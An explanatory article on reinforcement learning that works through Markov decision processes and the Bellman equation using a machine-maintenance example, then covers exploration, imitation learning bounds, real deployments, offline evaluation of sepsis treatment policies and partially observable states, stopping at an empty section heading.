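# Reinforcement learning for decisions with delayed consequences, and when to trust a learned policy

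## States, actions, rewards and policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions. A program chooses an action, the action changes the situation for the next choice, and a number called the reward measures how well things went. Over many trials, the program adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward. ACM (2025), the computing society that gives the Turing Award, says the method's successes include AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players in 2016 and 2017, and a stage in ChatGPT's training.

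Reinforcement learning is meant for problems in which the choice with the highest immediate reward can be the worst one in the long run. For example, suppose a workshop has a single machine. Each week that the machine is in good order, the manager can push it and earn 10, or ease it and earn 7. The machine has a 50% chance of being worn out the following week if pushed, and a 10% chance if eased. A worn-out machine earns nothing and needs a repair that costs 20 and takes the whole week, after which it is in good order again.

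Pushing always earns more in the current week than easing. But a manager who always pushes gets an average of two weeks of work between repairs, earns 20, and spends all 20 on the next repair, so the long-run profit is zero. A manager who always eases gets an average of ten weeks of work, earns 70, and pays 20 for the repair, which leaves a profit of 50 every eleven weeks.

*Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* describes a three-step training task with the same conflict between immediate and later rewards. The first step is worth between −4 and +4 points and the third between −48 and +48, so a player who looks only at the first step is considering the step that can change the score least.

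### The parts of a decision problem

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide a reinforcement learning problem between an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything the agent cannot change at will. At each time step, the agent receives the state, which is the information it bases its decision on, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a reward, which is a single number, and a new state. The steps can be successive stages of any process and need not be equally long.

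The reward counts as part of the environment even when the designer wrote the formula for it and the agent can predict it perfectly. The reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to set it at will.

A transition is the move from one state to the next. Chance usually affects the outcome, so a full description of the environment gives the probability of every possible next state s′ and reward r for each state s and action a, usually written p(s′, r | s, a). For the workshop, with a time step of one week, this description fits in three rows.

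| State | Action | Reward | Chance of good next week | Chance of worn next week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Push | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Good | Ease | 7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Worn | Repair | −20 | 1 | 0 |

A policy, written π, gives an action for each state, or a probability for each action available in that state. "Push whenever the machine is good" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". Unlike a plan fixed in advance, a policy specifies what to do in whichever state occurs.

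The return is the sum of rewards from a given moment on. Some tasks break naturally into episodes, such as games or trips through a maze, and there a plain sum will do. A workshop that runs indefinitely could have an infinite sum, so the usual definition shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G(t) = R(t+1) + γ R(t+2) + γ² R(t+3) + …

With γ = 0.9, two weeks of pushing and then a repair contribute 10 + 9 − 16.2 = 2.8 to the return, whereas the undiscounted sum is zero. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Values of γ closer to 1 give more weight to distant rewards. Discounting also keeps the total finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

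Because of chance, the same policy can produce many different returns from the same state. The value of a state under a policy, v(s), is the expected return, which is the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. The value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action once and following the policy afterwards. Unlike reward, which measures how good this week was, value measures how good a position the machine is in, given how the manager will run it.

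### The Markov property and the Bellman equation

These calculations all assume the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. A decision problem with this property is called a Markov decision process. Sutton and Barto treat the property as a requirement on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

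In the workshop, the Markov property means that a good machine that has run for six months since its last repair is no more likely to wear out next week than one just repaired. Real machines age, so "good" and "worn" are often too crude as states. Richard Bellman's *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957) addresses this difficulty in an example about inspecting and repairing a machine whose chance of breaking down depends on its age. Bellman's state was a list of counts, one for each possible source of trouble, giving the number of items made since that source was last examined. Because the state included the relevant age, the rest of the history could be ignored.

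Given the Markov property, values obey a simple relation. Split the first reward off a return, and what remains is the return from the next step, discounted once: G(t) = R(t+1) + γ G(t+1). Averaging both sides gives the Bellman equation:

v(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v(s′) ]

where the inner sum runs over every possible next state and reward. In words, the value of a state is the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value expected of the state that follows. The equation holds for every state, so a problem with n states yields n equations in n unknowns, and for γ below 1 they have exactly one solution.

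For the best possible policy, the average over the policy's actions gives way to a maximum over all actions:

v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v∗(s′) ]

Anyone who has the values v∗ can act well in the long run by looking only one step ahead, because v∗(s′) already accounts for all later consequences.

### The machine, worked in full

Write G for the value of a good machine and W for the value of a worn one. A worn machine offers no choice, so under any policy

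W = −20 + γG.

If the manager always pushes, the Bellman equation for a good machine is

G = 10 + γ(0.5G + 0.5W).

Put in γ = 0.9 and replace W:

G = 10 + 0.45G + 0.45(−20 + 0.9G)
G = 1 + 0.855G
G = 1 / 0.145 ≈ 6.9

If the manager always eases:

G = 7 + γ(0.9G + 0.1W)
G = 7 + 0.81G + 0.09(−20 + 0.9G)
G = 5.2 + 0.891G
G = 5.2 / 0.109 ≈ 47.7

Easing is therefore worth about seven times as much as pushing from the same starting state. Pushing makes zero profit in the long run, and it has a small positive value only because the earnings come before the cost, so discounting reduces the cost more.

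To check that easing is the best policy, not just better than always pushing, suppose the manager pushes for one week and eases ever after. Under easing, W = −20 + 0.9 × 47.7 ≈ 22.9. Pushing for one week is worth 10 + 0.9(0.5 × 47.7 + 0.5 × 22.9) ≈ 41.8, which is less than 47.7. Pushing brings in 3 more this week but raises the chance of a worn machine by 0.4. A worn machine is worth about 24.8 less than a good one, so the added risk lowers the discounted value of future rewards by 0.9 × 0.4 × 24.8 ≈ 8.9.

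The verdict depends on γ. Leaving γ as a symbol and solving the same equations gives

always push: G = 10 / (1 + 0.5γ)
always ease: G = (7 − 2γ) / [(1 − γ)(1 + 0.1γ)]

The two are equal when

10(1 − γ)(1 + 0.1γ) = (7 − 2γ)(1 + 0.5γ)
10 − 9γ − γ² = 7 + 1.5γ − γ²
3 = 10.5γ
γ = 2/7 ≈ 0.29

When the discount factor γ is below 2/7, pushing is optimal. A reward then loses more than two thirds of its weight with each week of delay, so the discounted repair bill is too small to be worth avoiding. Sutton and Barto set a simpler exercise on the same point, in which one action gives a reward of 1 immediately and another gives 2 a step later. The second action is better only when γ is above 1/2. Whoever chooses the discount factor therefore decides part of what counts as a good policy.

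### Learning without the probabilities

So far the manager has known the table, so solving the equations has required only computation, not learning. According to ACM, the standard theory of Markov decision processes assumes that everything about the process is known, while reinforcement learning allows the environment and the rewards to be unknown.

In the workshop example, a program that was not given the figures 0.5 and 0.1 could count how often each action leaves the machine worn, build an estimated table from the counts, and solve that. Or it could skip the table and average the returns that followed each action in each state. For a fixed policy, these averages converge to the true values as the number of visits grows. The program then shifts its policy towards the actions with higher estimates, gathers more experience and repeats the process.

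Another reason to learn is that some problems are too large to solve exactly. The rules of backgammon are fully known, but the game has about 10²⁰ positions, and Sutton and Barto estimated that solving its Bellman equation exactly would take the fastest computers of the day thousands of years. Programs for problems like this accept approximate answers. They replace the list of values with a function, today usually a neural network, that has far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states.

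A program that learns from experience, unlike one that solves equations, finds out only about the actions it takes. Suppose a learner in the workshop eases the machine once, early on, and by bad luck the machine wears out. If it pushes from then on, the return recorded for easing will be about −5.4 on average, while its estimate for pushing approaches 6.9. Even easing just once and pushing ever after is really worth about 11.3. But a learner that always takes the action with the best record will never ease again, so it will never collect the evidence that would correct its estimate.

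The remedy is exploration, or sometimes taking an action that does not look best in order to learn more about it. A common rule is to pick at random in a small fraction of steps and take the best-looking action in the rest. Sutton and Barto compared such rules on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each with ten actions and 1,000 steps. The learner that never explored found the best action in only about a third of the problems and earned an average reward of about 1 per step, compared with a best possible average of about 1.55. A learner that picked at random a tenth of the time usually found the best action, but it could not take that action more than 91% of the time because it kept exploring even when it had little left to learn.

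The risk of exploration depends on where it happens. In a simulated workshop, wearing out a machine wastes only computing time. In a real workshop, each experiment with pushing the machine risks a bill of 20, and in a hospital, an experiment may harm a patient.

### Two neighbouring problems

The ten-action problems in that comparison are bandit problems, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Each action has its own average payoff, unknown at the start, and the learner has to find the best one. Exploration matters just as much in these problems, but today's action has no effect on tomorrow's situation. If the workshop got a fresh machine every Monday at no charge, it would face a bandit problem, and pushing would be right because 10 is more than 7. If the actual workshop is treated as a bandit problem and the two actions are compared by the week's takings, the result is the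 policy worth 6.9 instead of the one worth 47.7.

Supervised learning uses examples that include the correct answer, such as labeled photographs, and aims to answer correctly on new cases. In reinforcement learning, the reward only grades the action taken, so a manager who pushes and earns 10 does not learn from that reward what easing would have earned. The workshop could be treated as a supervised problem by training a program to reproduce an experienced foreman's decisions, and this can work well. But the program would then be judged by how closely it matches the foreman, so if the foreman always pushes, the program will learn to always push too.

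### Where the ideas came from

In passages from his autobiography selected by his collaborator Stuart Dreyfus, Bellman traces the theory of dynamic programming to the summer of 1949 at RAND, a research institute in Santa Monica, where Ed Paxson suggested multistage decision processes as a topic. Bellman chose the name dynamic programming in the autumn of 1950.

In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) explained why it is impractical to list every possible sequence of decisions and pick the best. The list is far too long for even a moderate number of stages, and when chance plays a part the approach is "virtually impossible". It is also unnecessary, because a decision maker who knows what to do in the current state doesn't need to settle the later decisions yet. This reasoning led to the principle of optimality: whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be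 optimal for the state it led to. The Bellman equation for v∗ expresses this principle algebraically.

Bellman's 1954 paper gives an example in which a short-sighted rule is optimal. The owner of two gold mines has one delicate machine, which may break beyond repair each time it is used. The best policy is always to choose the mine with the higher ratio of immediate expected gain to immediate expected loss. Bellman then cited a counterexample by Karlin and Shapiro showing that this intuitive rule fails in more complicated problems.

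Bellman's 1957 paper grew out of a problem of replacing industrial equipment. He proved that, under conditions that keep the states linked to one another, the best total over N steps grows in proportion to N in the long run, at a rate that does not depend on the starting state. In the workshop, easing achieves this rate by earning 50 every eleven weeks, or about 4.5 a week.

None of this involved learning. In 1961, Marvin Minsky described the central problem of learning from results, which he called credit assignment, as working out which decisions in a long series deserve credit for its success. If winning a chess game takes a million internal decisions, Minsky argued, giving each a millionth of the credit will not work unless the decisions are largely independent. Credit assignment had already gone wrong in a program by Friedberg, which was meant to learn to write short computer programs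 by rewarding the individual instructions in the ones that worked. It took roughly a thousand times as long as pure chance would have.

Andrew Barto and his doctoral student Richard Sutton joined the two lines of work at the University of Massachusetts in the early 1980s. They used the Markov decision process as their framework but dropped the assumption that the learner knows the process. They also developed temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction of future reward using the prediction made one step later. Their textbook appeared in 1998, and in March 2025 ACM named them winners of the 2024 Turing Award.

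### What a high return establishes

When outcomes depend on chance, a policy no longer has a single return to maximise. Bellman recognised this in 1954 and proposed judging a policy by "some average value", as the field has mostly done since. The choice is reasonable, but an average can hide rare, large losses. A policy that earns 5 every week has the same average as one that earns 6 in 999 weeks out of 1,000 and loses 994 in the remaining one. A workshop with little cash might not survive that loss, so only the steady policy is safe for it.

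The average also includes only what the reward counts, which in the workshop is earnings and repair bills. If hard running sometimes injures an operator, neither the 6.9 nor the 47.7 accounts for that injury, and more training will not add it.

A policy's value applies only to the situations it is based on. Suppose the workshop takes on a tougher material that wears the machine out half the time at either speed. The policy of always easing stays the same, but its value falls from 47.7 to about −13.8, and pushing becomes the better choice. A record of good results with the old material would not indicate this change.

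In larger problems, the gap can occur within the original task. Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon played backgammon with exceptional skill, yet Sutton and Barto point out that it may choose badly in a large fraction of all possible positions, those that never come up against expert players. This is a side effect of learning from experience, which concentrates effort on the states that occur often. Only this focus makes a game of 10²⁰ positions manageable, but it means that states that seldom occur barely affect the average.

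A high average return shows only that a policy does well on average, under one reward, in the situations tried. Judging whether the policy is safe to use also requires knowing how bad its worst outcomes are, what harm the reward leaves out, and what the policy does in states that training rarely or never reached.

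## Deciding whether a problem calls for reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to find a policy, and it takes more setup than most because it needs a reward, many trials and somewhere to run them. Asking five questions in order shows whether a simpler method would work.

| Question | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| Do actions change later states? | One-step prediction or a bandit | Continue |
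| Does the outcome come late? | A rule that maximises the next reward, often a bandit | Continue |
| Is there already a good model of the system? | Continue | Planning or model predictive control |
| Is it possible to try actions safely, or to simulate them? | Imitation, or learning from past records | Continue |
| Are there good demonstrations? | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, with reinforcement learning if the aim is to beat the expert |

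### What each answer means

A shopkeeper deciding whether to put umbrellas by the door needs only a one-step prediction of rain, because the decision does not affect the weather and past records contain the right answer for every day. Choosing which of ten headlines to show each website visitor is a bandit problem, because one visitor's click does not change who comes next. Reinforcement learning is for problems in which actions change later states. Rawat (2026) gives examples in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*: a discount can make customers more willing to wait for the next one, and sending a driver on a trip leaves fewer drivers in the area. The data must also show such changes. In one stroke registry, patients' records hardly changed between steps.

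Even when actions have later effects, the next reward may be a good enough guide, as it was for the owner of two gold mines in Bellman's example. One way to check is to compare a rule based only on the next reward with one that accounts for later effects. Rawat did this for a simulated firm that offers discounts to 40 customers in turn, where frequent discounts reduce later demand. A rule that maximised the expected profit on each sale earned 3.61, the same as choosing discounts at random. Usually charging full price earned 3.95, which shows that the delayed effect mattered. This simple rule also beat a policy that reinforcement learning produced from past records, which earned 3.64.

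If the transition probabilities are known, a program can compute a good policy directly, as in the workshop example. Engineers often use model predictive control, in which a program uses a model of the system to find the best actions over the next few steps, carries out the first one, and then plans again from the resulting state.

Knowing even the general form of the model helps. Rawat simulated a monopolist choosing how much to produce in each of 500 periods and totalled each method's losses relative to perfect knowledge. A method that knew the costs and knew that demand was linear had only two numbers to estimate, and lost about 5 units. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that used none of this knowledge, lost 800 to 1,000. Rawat deliberately chose a problem that favours methods with the right structure built in, but some practical problems favour them too. In classic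 inventory problems, a well-tuned rule of reordering up to a fixed stock level beats off-the-shelf reinforcement learning with neural networks.

The fourth question matters because exploration leads to mistakes. Mistakes in a simulator are harmless, but the policy then learns to suit the simulator rather than the real system. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) point out in *Position* that policies trained purely in simulation often fail on physical robots, because friction and mass are hard to model precisely and parts wear out. On a live system, mistakes have to be small and reversible. Rawat rules out live exploration where a single mistake could be catastrophic and nothing is in place to catch it. In that case, it may still be possible to learn a policy from past records through offline reinforcement learning.

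If someone already does the task well, a program can copy them. Copying needs no exploration and no reward function. A reward function can be hard to write even when the task is easy to demonstrate. If trials can't be run safely and there are no demonstrations or usable records, it is sensible to keep the existing rule and start collecting data.

### Copying an expert

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state, as in the workshop foreman example.

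Supervised learning assumes that the cases a model meets in use resemble those it was trained on. This can fail for a cloned policy, because its own actions affect which states it meets next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed this effect in the racing game Super Tux Kart. They trained a program to steer by imitating a human player's laps on a track floating in space, where a kart that strays too far falls off. Most of the human's laps were very similar and contained little about how to recover from a mistake. Adding more of these laps did not reduce the number of falls.

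The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The expert always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The cloned policy sometimes ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck, because the data contained no examples of how to get out.

### How far errors can compound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a limit on the damage. Suppose a task lasts T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability per step that the clone chooses a different action from the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then

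expected cost of the clone ≤ expected cost of the expert + εT²

The T² comes from multiplying two bounds. The chance that the clone departs from the expert at some point in the run is at most εT, the sum of the chances at each step. After a departure, the clone may be in states that the expert never visited, where it could go wrong at every remaining step, making at most T mistakes. The product is εT².

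With an average error rate of ε = 0.001 over T = 100 steps, the bound on the extra loss is 0.001 × 100² = 10, out of a worst possible total of 100. A clone reaches this bound only if it makes its errors early. For example, a clone with a 10% chance of going wrong on the first step, and no errors on the expert's path after that, has an average error rate of 0.1/100 = 0.001. If it never recovers, it loses all 100 steps one time in ten, for an average loss of 10. If the chance of leaving the expert's path is instead 0.001 at every step, the average loss is about 4.9.

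For T = 1,000 the bound is 1,000, which is the worst possible total, so 99.9% accuracy on the expert's states doesn't guarantee any level of performance on a task of that length.

Long tasks are demanding even when errors do not compound. If errors are independent and the policy is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of getting through without any error is

100 steps: 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905
1,000 steps: 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.368

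If errors are independent, a policy that is 99.9% reliable per step has only about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without one. To raise that chance to 99%, the error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 steps. Assuming independence is optimistic for a cloned policy, because one error can take it to a state where another is more likely. However, many tasks can go well despite a few errors.

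### Letting the expert correct the learner

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first performs the task, and the program learns to imitate the expert's actions. Then the program performs the task, and the expert records the right action for each state the program reached. The program adds these corrections to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats the process. Over several rounds, the data come to include the states that the program's errors lead to.

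For a policy with error rate ε in the states that it reaches itself, Ross and colleagues proved that

expected cost of the policy ≤ expected cost of the expert + uεT

Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and does not grow with T. With u = 1, ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound on the extra cost is 0.1, compared with 10 for cloning. If even the expert cannot undo the mistake, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again εT².

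The comparison between 0.1 and 10 assumes the same ε in both cases, which may overstate DAgger's advantage. A policy trained with DAgger may make more errors because it has to match the expert near the edge of the track as well as in the middle. Even so, the kart in the game almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and it never fell off after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which gradually shifts control from the expert to a mixture of learned policies, the kart still fell off about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

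DAgger's main drawback is how much of the expert's time it takes. Each lap in the kart experiment produced about 1,000 images to label, and in theory the number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. The program also has to act while it is still bad at the task. That is harmless in a game, but on a road someone would have to be ready to take the wheel. DAgger can let the expert make some of the decisions in early rounds, which keeps the program out of states that a better policy would never reach.

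### When cloning is enough

The εT² bound starts from a given error rate. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a clone needs, and found that the length of the task does not always matter. Their clone minimises log loss, the usual training objective for language models. For each action the expert took, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to that action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same state, then with probability at least 1 − δ the clone's expected total reward falls short of the expert's by no more than

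8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, R is the largest possible total reward and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The number of steps does not appear. The proof works with whole runs instead of single steps: it limits the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in a run, and that chance shrinks as demonstrations accumulate.

This guarantee requires the expert's policy to be among the candidates, which it may not be if the expert is a person who uses information missing from the recorded state. The same parameters also have to serve all steps, as they do in a single neural network, because training a separate policy for each step brings back a factor of T. Finally, the total reward has to stay within a fixed range as the task gets longer. If each step can earn up to 1, R equals T and the shortfall grows in proportion to T, which is still much better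 than T².

Experts who act partly at random are harder to copy. When every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed grows, in the worst case, with the square of the number of steps in the task. Foster and colleagues also proved that asking the expert for corrections, as DAgger does, cannot in general improve on cloning with log loss unless the set of candidate policies has further structure. In their tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between cloned policies and the expert did not widen on longer tasks once rewards were put on a common scale.

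Log loss works well when actions are separate options, such as words or chess moves, because a clone can then match the expert exactly. A steering angle varies continuously, so a clone will nearly always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved that these small deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the task. For example, a deviation of 0.001 that grows by 10% at each step reaches about 14 after 100 steps.

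A policy that imitates an expert can amplify its own errors even in a stable system, where the effect of a disturbance dies away by itself. In the proof, the learner faces one of two systems and has too little data to tell which. Each system has its own expert, whose actions keep that system steady but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the expert. Any smooth policy that imitates the expert closely will amplify its own errors in one of the two systems.

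The result covers every method, including offline reinforcement learning, that learns only from the expert's data and produces a smooth, simple policy. It is a worst-case result, so it shows that such systems exist, not that they are typical. Simchowitz and colleagues found that more complex policies can avoid the problem in their example, and that simple cloning works if the demonstrations are varied enough. For systems that may be unstable, they proved that no method learning only from expert demonstrations can rule out exponential growth unless the data meet some such condition.

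Many robotics researchers already use action chunking, one of the more complex kinds of policy, in which the policy chooses a short sequence of actions and carries out the whole sequence before checking the state again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues explained why this helps in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025). In a stable system, the danger is that the clone reacts slightly wrongly to its own deviations. It doesn't react while a chunk is running, so the deviations have time to die away. With long enough chunks, the error over the whole run is at most a constant multiple of the error in training, however long the task is. Predicting several actions but using only the first doesn't give this protection.

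Chunking depends on the system being stable without feedback, which for a robot arm usually requires a low-level controller that moves the arm to each position the policy specifies. The arm also cannot respond to anything unexpected until the chunk ends. For systems that may be unstable, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding small random disturbances to some of the expert's runs while recording the action the expert intended. The data then include the expert's recoveries from small deviations. This takes one round of data collection instead of DAgger's many, but the expert must be able to recover, and the disturbances must be safe.

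### Training on the policy's own runs

Like DAgger, reinforcement learning can deal with unfamiliar states by training on the states that the policy itself reaches, but it uses a reward instead of an expert's corrections. A kart that drifts to the edge and falls gets a low return, and one that steers back gets a higher return, so the program can learn to recover without a demonstration. It can also become better than any available expert, whereas imitation learning trains a policy to match the expert.

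Without corrections, the program has to find good actions by trial and error, which usually takes many more runs, including bad ones. If the reward omits something the expert would care about, training may also remove good habits that a clone of the expert would have kept. The program can also remain unfamiliar with rare situations, as TD-Gammon did.

Learning from demonstrations and reinforcement learning work well together. According to Rawat, OpenAI first trained its InstructGPT language models on human demonstrations, then used people's comparisons of answers to train a reward model, and finally used reinforcement learning to increase the reward. The demonstrations provided a reasonable starting policy, and the later training did not need an expert to write the ideal answer each time.

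### Where reinforcement learning has worked

Early successes outside games include steering stratospheric balloons and controlling the plasma in tokamaks, which are experimental fusion reactors. Behdin and colleagues note that in both cases the developers trained the policy in advance and did not change it during use.

A trial published in 2022 directly compared reinforcement learning with the previous method of controlling cooling in commercial buildings. DeepMind worked with the building-management company Trane Technologies on a university campus and a mixed-use building. Every five minutes, the learned policy chose settings for the cooling plant, with energy use as a negative reward. It returned control to the existing rules whenever it found no action it predicted to be safe. For about three months at each site, control alternated daily between the learned policy and Trane's controllers.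 Rawat reports energy savings of 9% and 13%, with comfort limits met about as often as before.

This problem suits reinforcement learning because switching equipment on now affects temperatures later, and because model predictive control would need a separate physical model for each building. Savings were larger in cool weather and at low load, and both trials took place in the milder seasons, so the results may overstate what the method would save in a hot summer. Rawat does not count the better-known example of cooling in Google's data centres, because no public primary source shows that the controller used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control.

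Ride-hailing is another good fit, since every trip moves a driver to a new place. In 2021 Lyft introduced a matching system that keeps updating its estimates from live results. Before the global launch, the company ran switchback experiments, which alternate between the old and new methods over set periods. Behdin and colleagues report that the new system added millions of rides and over $30 million in revenue a year.

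DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, now uses learned policies in Brazil to control how long to hold a possible match between a driver and an order. *EXHOLD* (2026) reports sustained gains in completed trips. Its developers compared settings in simulation, and the setting that performed best there also transferred most reliably to live tests. The policy in *ALIGN-HOLD* (2026) also learned in a simulator. It went into service after a large online experiment, with more completed trips, higher driver income and fewer passenger cancellations.

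Cursor Tab, which suggests code edits to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day. Its developers use reinforcement learning to update the policy from users' reactions, in cycles of about two hours. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2025 result in which the system showed 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But the training maximises the reward for one suggestion at a time, so the problem is closer to a bandit problem. The same is true of the last stage of InstructGPT's training, in which each answer gets one score and the episode ends. Both are successes for reinforcement learning algorithms, but they provide little evidence about how well those algorithms handle decisions with delayed consequences.

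Rawat found that deployed systems usually use the learned policy for a small part of a larger process. In DiDi's dispatch system, for example, an existing method assigns drivers every two seconds, and reinforcement learning supplies only the long-run values that the assignment method uses as weights. Gains over a strong existing method are typically 1% or 2%. This can be worth a lot to a large company, but a smaller organisation may not recover the cost of building and monitoring the system. Companies also have little reason to publish failed trials, so the published cases cannot show how often reinforcement learning works.

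Even a large body of published results may rest on the wrong comparison. *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* (2026) looks at policies for managing software services and concludes that current evidence cannot settle whether learning improves on existing practice. It calls for comparisons with the controllers operators use, under the kinds of disturbance that occur in production.

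### Treatment studies and simple baselines

Medical treatment seems well suited to reinforcement learning because a dose changes the patient's condition, the outcome may come days later, and accurate models of the patient are seldom available. But doctors cannot let a program experiment freely on patients, so researchers usually train and judge policies on past records.

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024) examined this practice with more than 17,000 evaluation runs on intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Every four hours, a policy chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of a drug that raises blood pressure. Luo and colleagues compared four reinforcement learning methods with a program that imitated the clinicians and policies that nobody would recommend, such as choosing doses at random or always giving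 the maximum.

In one comparison, the reward at each step was the negative of a standard risk score, with a further penalty for death, so a return, or total reward, closer to zero is better. The patients' actual treatment had an average return of −4.39. The evaluation used weighted importance sampling, which estimates a policy's value by giving more weight to recorded cases in which the doctors acted as the policy would have.

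| Policy | Estimated return |
|---|---|
| Deep Q-network (reinforcement learning) | −3.79 |
| Random doses | −3.84 |
| Conservative Q-learning (reinforcement learning) | −4.10 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −4.22 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning (reinforcement learning) | −4.58 |
| Maximum doses | −4.62 |
| Implicit Q-learning (reinforcement learning) | −5.83 |

Random doses scored better than three of the four reinforcement learning methods and better than the clinicians. Random treatment is unlikely to have helped patients more than their doctors did, so the estimates are probably unreliable. A different estimation method, known as doubly robust, supports this because it moved the policy of always giving maximum doses from near the bottom to just behind the deep Q-network.

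These results show that scoring better than clinicians is weak evidence of better treatment when random doses can do so too. They do not show that reinforcement learning would harm patients with sepsis, or that it could never help them. Luo and colleagues found that many earlier studies left out random policies and supervised learning as baselines. Including them takes little work, and if a random policy outscores the clinicians, researchers have reason to doubt the evaluation before they rely on it to judge the learned policy.

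## Defining the state, the time step and the horizon

Before training starts, someone has to decide what information the policy will receive, how often it will act and how far ahead consequences will count. Training and testing usually both depend on these choices, so if one of them is wrong, a policy can score well in every test and still fail in use.

### Situations that look alike

Recorded measurements often lack information that the Markov property requires, so two situations that need different actions can look the same.

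For example, low blood pressure may mean that a patient has lost fluid or that the heart is failing. Extra fluid helps in the first case but can harm the patient in the second. Suppose that 70% of patients with a certain low reading have lost fluid. Giving fluid is worth +10 for them and −20 for the other 30%, and withholding it is worth 0. A policy that receives only the blood pressure must treat all these patients alike. Giving fluid to everyone is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 per patient on average, which is better than giving none, so the best policy for this state harms 30% of these patients.

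Records can make the same policy look much better than it is. Suppose doctors examined each patient and gave fluid only to those who had lost it, but nobody recorded the examination. Every recorded use of fluid has a result of +10. A program trained on these records will learn that fluid is worth 10 at this blood pressure and recommend it for everyone. An evaluation that uses the same records and the same state will also give 10. In use, the policy is worth 1, whereas the doctors achieved 7.

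Something missing from the data influenced both the treatment and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't help, because they all lack the examination.

Averaging can also make different patients look alike. If one patient's blood glucose stays at 7 mmol/L for four hours and another's climbs from 3 to 11, both may average 7, a normal value, even though the second patient's glucose was first dangerously low and then too high. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, warn that the four-hour averages common in sepsis research can hide severe episodes of both low and high glucose.

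### Inferring what is hidden

The best remedy is to record the missing information. If that is impossible, the state can include some history, such as the last few measurements and treatments. The state then distinguishes a glucose level of 8 that is falling after insulin from one that is rising after a meal. However, with a longer history, fewer past cases resemble any given one, so the program has less to learn from.

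A partially observable Markov decision process deals with the problem more formally. It separates the true state, which is hidden, from the observation that the decision maker receives, and it includes the probability of each observation in each hidden state. The policy acts on a belief, which is a probability for every possible hidden state. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′:

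b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts where the hidden state has moved, and the factor in front adjusts that prediction for what was observed.

In the blood pressure example, suppose a small test dose of fluid raises the pressure in 80% of patients who have lost fluid and in 20% of those with a failing heart. The belief that a patient has lost fluid starts at 0.7. It becomes 0.56/0.62 ≈ 0.90 if the pressure rises and 0.14/0.38 ≈ 0.37 if it doesn't. Full treatment is worthwhile only when the belief is above 2/3, so the policy should treat only the patients whose pressure rose. It then helps 56% of all patients and harms 6%, for an average of 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 4.4, minus any loss from the test itself.

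Given the current belief, earlier history doesn't improve predictions of what happens next, so the belief has the Markov property even though the observation doesn't. But updating the belief requires knowing all the probabilities, and finding the exact best policy is impractical for most real problems. Researchers therefore often use a recurrent neural network, which carries a summary of the past from one step to the next.

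Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained such a network on intensive-care records. It condensed each patient's measurements and treatments so far into 128 numbers, and was trained to reproduce the current measurements and predict the next ones. Such a summary can capture a trend or the effect of an earlier dose, but it cannot recover information from an examination that left no trace in the records.

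A test has a cost now and a benefit later, so a policy that looks only a few steps ahead will test too little. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) reports a comparison, on a simulated diagnosis task, between a planner that maximised reward and one that also valued information. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, both planners made about six observations and behaved identically, because the horizon was too short to cover the observations needed to tell the cases apart. With γ = 0.99, the planner that valued information had a success rate 7 percentage points higher.

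### How far ahead to look

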